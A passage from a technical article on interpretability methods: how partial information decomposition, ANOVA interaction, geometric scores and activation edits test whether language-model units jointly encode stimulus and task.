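| What the experimenter shuffles | What stays intact | What a real value above the shuffled ones indicates |
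|---|---|---|
| all activations | nothing but the overall distribution | some dependence on stimulus or task |
| activations between tasks, within each stimulus and wording | the stimulus effect | some dependence on the task |
| what is left after subtracting a stimulus effect and a task effect | both separate effects | a combination that addition can't explain, if the leftover spread is similar in every cell |

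Only the third shuffle tests for conjunctive encoding. A unit that responds only to the stimulus may have a higher synergy value than the first shuffle produces, because its joint term is still biased.

Corrected values sometimes fall below zero for units with no information. It is better to leave them negative, because rounding them up to zero would make the average over many such units positive again.

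### Synergy is not interaction

Even with perfect estimates, synergy would not be a test for conjunctive encoding. In the example used to illustrate the definition, the additive unit had activations of 0, 2, 3 and 5, and the conjunctive unit had 0, 2, 3 and 9. Each unit has four distinct activations, and relabeling 5 as 9 turns the first set into the second. Any decomposition that ignores the labels of outcomes must therefore assign both units the same synergy.

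The interaction in an analysis of variance, the standard statistical method for crossed designs, does distinguish them. The table compares it with synergy, without noise or bins and with all four cells equally common:

| Neither | Food only | Translation only | Both | Interaction | Syn, MMI | Syn, Bertschinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
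| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 |

The third row is Y = S + C, which has no interaction. Each source alone provides 0.5 bit about Y and both together provide 1.5 bits, so synergy exceeds redundancy by 0.5 bit. Synergy is therefore at least 0.5 bit unless redundancy is negative. Across the five measures that James and colleagues compare, synergy ranges from 0.5 to 1 bit.

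Simple addition produces synergy here because the total is ambiguous. An activation of 1 could come from food without translation or translation without food. C determines the activation only in combination with S, so C gives 0.5 bit about the activation alone and 1 bit once S is known. If translation added 2 instead of 1, all four totals would differ and the Bertschinger synergy would fall from 1 bit to 0, even though the unit would still be additive.

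Information theory has a separate measure of three-way dependence, which captures whatever the pairwise relationships leave undetermined, but it doesn't solve the problem either. The AND unit has a clear interaction, yet its three-way dependence is zero because, as James and colleagues note, the pairwise relationships fully determine it.

One weakness of interaction is that it depends on the scale of measurement. Activations of 1, 2, 3 and 6 have an interaction of 2, but their logarithms have none, since food doubles the activation under both tasks. Information measures are unaffected by such changes of scale, which is an advantage when the scale is arbitrary. But the scale of a neuron's activation is not arbitrary, because the model multiplies the raw value by fixed weights before passing it on, so the interaction in raw activations is the better test for this purpose.

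### Geometric tests

Other tests treat all the activations in a layer as a point in space and examine how the points for different cells are arranged. If the population adds a stimulus part to a task part, changing the task moves every stimulus's point the same distance in the same direction. Neuroscientists measure how close a population comes to this in two ways.

*Cross-condition generalisation performance* (CCGP) is the accuracy of a linear classifier on conditions absent from its training data. For example, the classifier might be trained to distinguish two tasks on some stimuli and tested on others. Chance accuracy is 0.5. The *parallelism score* (PS) measures how consistently a change of task shifts activations in the same direction across stimuli. Each stimulus has a difference vector, which is its average activations under one task minus those under the other. The PS is the average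 cosine of the angles between these vectors. Parallel vectors score 1, vectors at right angles score 0 and opposite vectors score −1.

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, applied both measures to a reversal-learning task. In each session, the model had to choose "left" or "right" for each of four made-up words, such as "baf" and "teq". A correct choice earned $25 or $5, and a wrong one earned nothing. Each session had two contexts, and every correct choice in one was wrong in the other. The context switched every 15 to 32 trials without announcement.

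The first answer after a switch is bound to be wrong. Someone who realises from that error that the context has changed can get the other three words right at once, while someone who has learned each word separately will make the same mistake on each of them. Zeng and Wang therefore classified a session as showing inference if accuracy on the first new word after that initial trial was significantly above chance. In these sessions, accuracy after a single error rose to above 90% for people and about 80% for language models.

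The researchers ran 30 sessions on each of 11 Llama and Qwen models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The prompt listed the earlier trials with their correct responses, even when the model had answered incorrectly. Only 16.2% of the sessions showed inference, and the share increased with model size.

For the geometric analysis, they took activations from the intermediate layers just before the response and kept only correct trials. They measured how well context generalised across words, and how well the identity of the word generalised across contexts:

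| Measure | Word, without inference | Word, with inference | Context, without inference | Context, with inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.788 | 0.862 |
| CCGP | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.754 | 0.850 |
| PS | 0.954 | 0.966 | 0.407 | 0.495 |

The word could be decoded almost perfectly from the activations whether or not the model showed inference. All three measures for context differed significantly between the two cases, most clearly in the higher layers, where CCGP rose from 0.814 to 0.916.

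Context could also be decoded before the new word appeared, with about 0.90 accuracy even in sessions without inference. So the models had usually tracked the context, and the sessions with inference differed more in how regularly the activations were arranged by context. In a related analysis that grouped trials by context, response and reward, PS before the new word appeared rose from about 0.60 to 0.70.

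These scores need carefully chosen null distributions, partly because the grouped version of PS takes the best of 24 ways of pairing the conditions, which raises the score even for random data. For ordinary decoding, Zeng and Wang shuffled the labels. For CCGP and PS, they shuffled the order of the dimensions separately within each condition, which preserves the values in each condition but destroys any direction the conditions share.

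The difference between sessions may partly reflect model size rather than inference. Larger models showed inference more often and tended to have a more regular geometry, and the significance test did not control for this because it shuffled sessions across models.

Two training experiments address this by comparing models with their earlier versions. In the first, fine-tuning on other sequences of the task, with new words, raised the share of sessions showing inference from 16.2% to 76.1%. PS for context rose from 0.481 to 0.638 and CCGP from 0.591 to 0.666. The second experiment trained the models only to make the difference vectors parallel, with no text prediction. The share of sessions showing inference rose to 43.2%, and accuracy on the first new word rose from 0.45 to 0.63. Applying this training to the lower layers alone had little effect, while applying it to the middle or higher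 layers raised accuracy by 17 to 21 points.

The second result is good evidence that the geometry matters. But calculating the difference vectors for training required the true context, response and reward of every trial, so the models could have benefited from this information about the task as well as from the parallel arrangement.

High scores on both measures indicate that a population has a reusable task direction, but they don't rule out conjunctive units. Suppose that when the task changes, one unit always changes by 3, while a second goes up by 1 for one stimulus and down by 1 for the other. The difference vectors for the two stimuli are (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. A classifier that relies on the first unit generalises perfectly, even though the second unit encodes only the exclusive-or of stimulus and task.

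PS also doesn't depend on vector length. In the unit with activations 0, 2, 3 and 9, translation adds 3 without food and 7 with it. Both changes are positive, so PS is 1 even though the unit is conjunctive. For a single unit, PS can only show whether the task effect changes sign.

Units that encode "left" or "right" can also produce a low score. In the reversal task, every word is an opposite-answer item, so when the context switches, the activity of these units shifts one way for some words and the other way for the rest. This may be one reason PS for context stayed near 0.5 just before the response.

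### What published decompositions measure

Several studies have applied PID to language models, but with other sources and targets. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) used pairs of attention heads as sources. They gave models prompts from six categories of cognitive task and recorded the length of each head's output vector at each of 100 generated tokens. They then applied a version of PID for time series, which measures the information that the two heads' current activity provides about their later activity.

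Pairs of heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, while pairs in the early and late layers were mostly redundant. This pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads lowered scores on a mathematics benchmark more than adding it to random heads. In reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, updating only the most synergistic half of the heads worked better than updating only the most redundant half. In supervised fine-tuning, the choice made no significant difference.

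The results suggest that synergy identifies heads that matter for performance. But the analysis averages over all the prompts, so task is not a variable in it. Using the length of the output also discards its direction, so a head that writes quite different content with equal strength under two tasks looks the same under both. An older paper, *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (Proca, Rosas and colleagues, 2022), arranged its sources in the same way, with neurons as sources and the next layer as the target. It found that synergy increased as small networks learned several tasks.

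Vision-language models are more promising for separating stimulus from task context, because the image is often the content and the text contains the question. Xiu and colleagues used image and text as sources and the model's multiple-choice answer as the target. They tested 26 models with up to 90 billion parameters and estimated the Bertschinger measure with a neural network. They estimated what each source contributed alone by replacing the other with random noise of a similar scale.

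On a benchmark of general visual reasoning and on one of two tests for invented details, the models relied mainly on synergy. On the other such test and on medical questions, synergy was lower and more of the information was unique to the text. But the text source includes the request and everything else in the wording, and a high value for the text may reflect what the model already knows about the subject. The target is also the answer rather than a unit, even in the layer-by-layer analysis, where Xiu and colleagues first convert each layer's activations into a prediction of the answer.

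Some studies use PID terms more loosely. *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026) estimates how much visual and how much language information each attention head holds. It labels heads with very little of either "redundant" and heads dominated by one kind as specific to that kind. It calls the rest synergy heads. Under PID's definitions, one of these heads might hold two separate pieces of unique information and no synergy.

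Other work decomposes the model's reasoning. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses MMI to separate the information individual internal components provide from the information that requires several components together. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) uses the earlier steps of a written solution and the current step as sources, and the final answer as the target. A step with mostly redundant information is probably repeating earlier work. Its score identified repetitive steps over 10 points more accurately than methods based on text similarity or information gain.

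*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) comes closest to dividing up a text prompt. It measures what two source texts, such as two witness statements, reveal about a third text. It blocks attention between the sources so that neither affects how the model represents the other. This suits witness statements, but if the sources were an instruction and a piece of content, the block would stop the content tokens from responding to the instruction. That would remove some of the conjunctive encoding the experimenter wanted to measure.

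## Changing the task inside the model while the prompt stays fixed

Rewriting the instruction to switch the task also changes the tokens. Even if the two instructions differ by one character, such as the number in "Is the edge in Fact 1 present?", a unit that responds to that character looks like one that responds to the task. Varying the wording reduces this problem but can't remove it, because different instructions always require different tokens.

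An experimenter can also leave the prompt alone and change the model's activations. The experimenter runs many prompts under each of two instructions, averages the activations at a chosen layer for each instruction, and subtracts the first average from the second. Adding the difference to the activations of a new prompt with the first instruction may make the model behave as if it had received the second. Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (4, 1) when the question is about the museum and (1, 3) when it is about the café. Adding the difference, (−3, 2), to a new museum prompt's activations of (5, 1) gives (2, 3), and every later layer uses the edited values.

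This kind of edit grew out of research on few-shot prompts. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the function vector, a sum of attention-head outputs, and found that it could trigger a task even in ordinary text that looked nothing like the prompts it came from. Task vectors, which Hendel and colleagues proposed the same year, don't require choosing attention heads. According to *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026), they come directly from the residual stream, the running total at each token to which every layer adds its output.

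Neither method works in every case. Li and colleagues could trigger tasks in Gemma 3 models by copying activations, but not with function vectors. Researchers also usually apply both methods to prompts that don't specify a task, which is an easier test than overriding an instruction in the prompt.

### The graph-facts experiment

Mohapatra and Bassett ran this test. Each of their prompts describes a small graph by stating whether each of three one-way connections (A → B, B → C and A → C) is present, so there are eight possible graphs. The points have made-up names such as "Pibepaka", and all the prompts that share a set of names form a *vocabulary group*.

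| Task | The answer is "true" when |
|---|---|
| Compose path | A → B and B → C are both present |
| Read direct edge | A → C is present |
| Read fact 1 | A → B is present |
| Read fact 2 | B → C is present |

The model answers with a letter, and a reversible key gives the letter's meaning. In the set that compares the first two tasks, each vocabulary group has

8 graphs × 2 instructions × 2 answer keys × 3 assignments of names × 2 wordings = 192 prompts.

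The prompt set for the edit uses the two fact-reading tasks and varies the order of the statements instead of the names and wording, which gives 8 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 prompts per group. In half of these, one of the two facts is present and the other is absent, so the two tasks have opposite answers. The 16 groups together contain 512 opposite-answer prompts and 512 same-answer prompts.

Before editing anything, the researchers measured how components affect each other under different instructions. They used five models: Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B, and Falcon-H1 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. In each, they chose three attention heads at increasing depth (H1, H2 and H3) and a later point in the residual stream. At each of these sites, they found a direction along which the activations differ between the two tasks. They then pushed one head's output forward by two standard deviations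 along its direction, pushed it back by two in a separate run, and recorded the position of each later site along its own direction:

influence = (position after forward push − position after backward push) / 4

With the same graph facts, H1's influence on H3 in the smaller Falcon model was 0.0107 when the task was to compose a path and 0.0238 when it was to read the direct edge. The influence more than doubled but remained small, since moving H1 by one standard deviation moved H3 by about 0.02 standard deviations.

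The pattern of influence changed with the task in all five models. In the four models where the researchers compared the two, influence changed more than each site's importance for the answer. But that comparison is weak because the residual-stream site accounts for at least 97.8% of the squared size of the importance pattern. Among the heads alone, influence changed more in two models and importance changed more in the other two.

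### Switching the question without rewriting it

Mohapatra and Bassett edited Gemma and Qwen because both models answered all 1,024 fact-reading prompts correctly. The edit uses a vector to change the residual stream just before layer 12, at the token that specifies which fact to read and at every later token. The vector is the average activation under "Read fact 2" minus the average under "Read fact 1". They calculated it from four other vocabulary groups, using only graphs where both facts are present or both are absent. On these graphs, both instructions have the same answer, so the vector doesn't include the difference between "true" and "false".

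They added the vector when the prompt asked for fact 1 and subtracted it when the prompt asked for fact 2, using the same vector for every graph. The margins in the table are differences in *logits*, the scores that a model converts into probabilities.

| | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite-answer prompts that switched to the other answer | 512 of 512 | 512 of 512 |
| Same-answer prompts that kept their answer | 512 of 512 | 512 of 512 |
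| Average margin for the written question's answer, before the edit | 8.99 | 24.10 |
| The same margin after the edit | −8.97 | −24.13 |

Two random edits of matching size changed no answers in either model. With the real edit, the models favoured the other question's answer as strongly as they had favoured the original answer.

The researchers also measured which facts H2 and H3 respond to. They compared each head's outputs on pairs of prompts that differ in one fact, and averaged the squared distance between them. Here are the results when the written question asks for fact 1:

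| Head | Response to fact 1, before and after | Response to fact 2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, H2 | 81.6 → 8.4 | 6.5 → 83.5 |
| Gemma, H3 | 16.4 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 16.7 |
| Qwen, H2 | 23.4 → 2.9 | 3.8 → 22.7 |
| Qwen, H3 | 63.4 → 2.1 | 1.6 → 66.3 |

The shift extended beyond these heads. Each head was scored from −1 to 1, with positive scores meaning that it had moved towards the other fact. The median head in the last third of the layers after the edit scored 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen. The pattern of influence between sites also moved towards the pattern that the other written question produces. The squared distance to that pattern fell by 93.2% in Gemma and 76.7% in Qwen.

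Mohapatra and Bassett also tested whether knowing the internal task helps predict how one head will affect another. For each prompt, they pushed H2 in two directions, recorded how H3 moved, and built a linear map from changes in H2 to changes in H3, once with the edit and once without it. They then replaced H2's output with its value from a prompt that differed in one fact, and used the maps to predict H3's response. The map for the matching internal task had a mean squared error 53.6% lower than the average of the two maps in Gemma, and 5.0% lower in Qwen.

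The 5.0% figure makes the Qwen result look stronger than it is. In Qwen, the matching map's error was 81% of the error from predicting no change in H3, compared with 18% in Gemma, so the Qwen map explained little even with the right task. The researchers also tested each map on the prompt it came from, so the result doesn't show that a map would work on new prompts.

### How much the edit establishes

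The design partly guarantees the perfect switching rate. The two versions of a prompt are identical up to the number of the fact, so their activations are too, and the edit covers every token where they could differ. Copying all of those activations from the matching prompt with the other question would necessarily have made the model give that prompt's answer. The more informative result is that an average from prompts with other names works just as well.

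The same vector worked for every graph, so the model probably combines the question with the facts mainly after layer 12. If it had already looked up the requested fact by layer 12, the edit would have had to swap that fact's value for the other's, and the right change would have varied between graphs.

In a related experiment, Mohapatra and Bassett changed a fact instead of the task, by adding the difference between "present" and "absent" to the activations on the fact's tokens. This moved the answer more when the task depended on that fact than when it didn't, by 13 to 17 logits in Gemma and 36 to 52 in Qwen. They then kept the changed fact but restored later activations, on the tokens after the question, to their original values. This removed about half of the gap between tasks in Gemma and nearly all of it in Qwen, so much of the combined effect of task and fact passes through those tokens.

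A more serious limitation is that the vector is calculated from the same two instructions it replaces. It contains whatever differs between them on average, including the difference between the characters "1" and "2", so later layers may be receiving only the information that the number was a 2. To rule this out, an experimenter could calculate the vector from numbered questions and apply it to prompts that ask about "the first connection", or to prompts that show the task by example. Function vectors have passed tests of this kind, but Mohapatra and Bassett didn't report one for their edit.

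The shift in H2 and H3 doesn't show that these heads combine the facts with the task. The researchers chose them from heads whose outputs separated "true" from "false" and measured them at the prompt's last token. A head that only carries the answer would show the same shift, because it responds to whichever fact decides the answer. Restoring either head to its unedited output, with the edit still active elsewhere, reversed only 0.6% to 1.6% of the change in the answer margin. The switch must therefore depend mostly on other heads, or on many heads that can compensate for one another.

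Mohapatra and Bassett didn't compute a PID, so their results don't reveal how much of any unit's information is unique or synergistic. But an experimenter could treat the edit as a second way of setting the task and cross it with the written question. Here are two idealised units from the museum and café example:

| Written question | Edit | Unit that follows the written word | Unit that follows the internal task |
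|---|---|---|---|
| museum | none | 1 | 1 |
| museum | towards café | 1 | 0 |
| café | none | 0 | 0 |
| café | towards museum | 0 | 1 |

Rewriting the question changes both units, and they can be distinguished only by the edited rows. The comparison works only for units after the edit, because the edit can't affect earlier layers or earlier tokens.

This supports treating the task context as a separate variable. An experimenter can set it independently of the facts and the tokens, and later components then behave as they do under the other instruction. In these two models, the activations therefore contain something that corresponds to C and controls the answer. That conclusion rests on a pair of questions that differ by one character, so it may not extend to tasks as different as translating a text and judging its tone.

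### Splitting up the effect of an intervention

A PID splits up information. Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, splits up the effect of setting a variable. The notation E[Y | do(S = s)] means the average of Y when an experimenter sets S to s, whatever value S would otherwise have had. Jansma measures how much control S offers over Y by the largest difference that setting S can make:

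effect(S) = max over s and s′ of ( E[Y | do(S = s)] − E[Y | do(S = s′)] )

The definition of effect(C) is the same, and effect(S,C) allows the experimenter to set both variables at once. The parts then follow the pattern of a PID that uses minimum mutual information (MMI):

Red = min( effect(S), effect(C) )

Unq_S = effect(S) − Red

Unq_C = effect(C) − Red

Syn = effect(S,C) − Red − Unq_S − Unq_C

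No part can be negative. For more than two variables, Jansma uses Möbius inversion to recover the parts from overlapping totals.

Take the AND unit, with S and C independent and each equal to 1 with probability p. If the experimenter sets S to 1, the unit copies C, so its average activation is p. If the experimenter sets S to 0, the activation is always 0. So effect(S) = p, and effect(C) = p by symmetry. Setting both variables can move the activation all the way from 0 to 1, so effect(S,C) = 1. Redundancy is therefore p, the unique parts are 0, and synergy is 1 − p. The same steps give the other gates:

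| Gate | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Red 0.1, Syn 0.9 | Red 0.5, Syn 0.5 | Red 0.9, Syn 0.1 |
| OR | Red 0.9, Syn 0.1 | Red 0.5, Syn 0.5 | Red 0.1, Syn 0.9 |
| Exclusive-or | Red 0.8, Syn 0.2 | Red 0, Syn 1 | Red 0.8, Syn 0.2 |
| Copy S | Unq_S 1 | Unq_S 1 | Unq_S 1 |

For example, when both inputs to an OR gate are usually 0, switching on either one is nearly always enough to turn the output on, so control is mostly redundant. When both are usually 1, turning the output off generally requires setting both to 0, so control is mostly synergistic.

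Jansma also applied the method to a small language model that rates the sentiment of a sentence. The interventions added words to the end of 25 openings, such as "this movie is", and the outcome was the change in the model's positivity score. "Horribly bad" had a strong negative redundant effect, because either word alone lowers the score. With "really bad", the negative effect was mostly unique to "bad". "Not bad" had a strong positive synergistic effect, together with a negative redundant one, because the model treats "not" and "bad" as negative words when each appears alone. (Jansma used a version of the measure that keeps the sign of each effect.)

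The results match what a reader would expect, but Jansma chose the three phrases to illustrate the three parts. Both sources are also content, and the model performs only one task. To apply the method to stimulus and task, an experimenter could vary the facts and the question in a crossed set of prompts, or change them inside the model as Mohapatra and Bassett did.

Even then, the synergistic part would not be a test for conjunctive encoding, because an additive unit with activations of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 has the same redundancy and synergy, 0.5 each, as the AND unit at p = 0.5. The measure can also miss conjunctive encoding, as it does for the museum and café unit that carries the correct answer. Changing the stimulus from both closed to both open raises that unit's activation from 0 to 1 under either task. Setting the task as well can't produce a larger change, so the measure counts the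 whole effect as unique to the stimulus.

### Whether observation is enough

Jansma's paper is partly a response to *Decomposing causality into its synergistic, unique, and redundant components* (Martínez-Sánchez, Arranz and Lozano-Durán, 2024), whose method, SURD, needs no interventions. SURD starts from the mutual information between observed variables, called sources, and the later value of a target. For each value of the target, it ranks the sources by how much information they provide. With two sources, the smaller amount is redundant, the difference between the smaller and larger amounts is unique, and any information the pair provides beyond the larger amount is synergistic. SURD also measures a "causality leak", the share of the target's uncertainty that the observed variables don't explain.

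Martínez-Sánchez and colleagues work on fluid dynamics, where the case for observation is strong. Interventions can be expensive, unethical or impossible, as with the stock market of 2008. They may also push a system out of its natural state, so that the experiment measures behaviour that would not otherwise occur. Across the 17 test cases, SURD always gave results consistent with how the variables depend on each other, and none of the four older methods in the comparison did.

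Jansma objects that no quantity computed only from a joint distribution can measure causation. For the unit that copies S while S and C agree in 90% of prompts, SURD would assign 0.531 bit of redundant causality to S and C together. But setting C has no effect on this unit, so Jansma's method classifies the whole effect as unique to S.

They also disagree about how many parts a decomposition should have. SURD omits some forms of redundancy, such as that between a pair of variables and a third. Jansma argues that this omission mixes up different sources of causal influence, and that the number of parts grows quickly because there are that many ways to share control. Martínez-Sánchez and Lozano-Durán (2025), in *Observational causality by states and interaction type for scientific discovery*, defend the shorter list as the only workable option for large systems. With nine variables, a PID has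 more than 10²³ parts, while their newer method has 512, plus another 512 for cases where a source makes the outcome harder to predict.

They also say that an observational method has to assume that a variable's direct causes contain all the relevant probabilistic information about it, and that statistical dependence and independence reflect the causal structure rather than coincidence. On their account, redundancy and synergy mean something different in this method than in a PID, so the same labels may refer to different quantities.

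Jansma's argument about causation is the stronger one for language models, because an experimenter can easily rewrite a prompt or edit an activation without harming anyone. In a crossed prompt set, the experimenter has already set the stimulus and the task independently, and Jansma points out that setting a randomly assigned variable gives the same probabilities as observing it. The dispute therefore matters mainly for logs of ordinary requests, where the experimenter doesn't control which content occurs with which task. It also matters when the sources are components of the model, because crossing the prompts doesn't set the activation of any head.

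The worry about unnatural states applies to activation edits. A random edit of the same size shows that size alone doesn't cause a switch, but not that the real edit produces activations the model would ever have by itself. After the graph-facts edit, the answer margins and influence patterns resemble those under the other written question, which is somewhat reassuring.

### The dependence on frequencies that remains

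Setting S and C independently removes any redundancy caused by their correlation in the prompts, but the results can still depend on how common each value is. When an experimenter sets only S, C keeps varying, so effect(S) is an average over the values C takes. This is why the AND unit's synergy falls from 0.9 to 0.1 as p rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Only effect(S,C) doesn't depend on how common the values are, because both variables are set.

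Jansma found the same dependence in cellular automata, which are rows of cells that update by a fixed rule. Under rule 90, each cell becomes the exclusive-or of its two neighbours. The neighbours' control over the cell is entirely synergistic when every combination of values is equally common, but entirely redundant when all the other cells are 0, because switching on either neighbour is then enough to switch on the cell.

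One response is to fix the frequencies by convention. Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, always set the inputs independently and make all their values equally common. Their axioms then imply that redundancy is zero, so synergy is I(Y;S,C) − I(Y;S) − I(Y;C). This gives 0.189 bit for the AND unit and 1 bit for exclusive-or. The zero redundancy depends on a chain rule that MMI and the Bertschinger measure don't satisfy. The additive unit Y = S + C also still has 0.5 bit of synergy, more than the AND unit.

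A uniform distribution also depends on which values the experimenter includes. Jansma's measure gives zero synergy for the unit that carries the correct answer when the experimenter includes all four museum and café stimuli. If the experimenter keeps only the opposite-answer items, setting the stimulus or the task alone doesn't change the unit's average activation, so the entire effect is synergistic.
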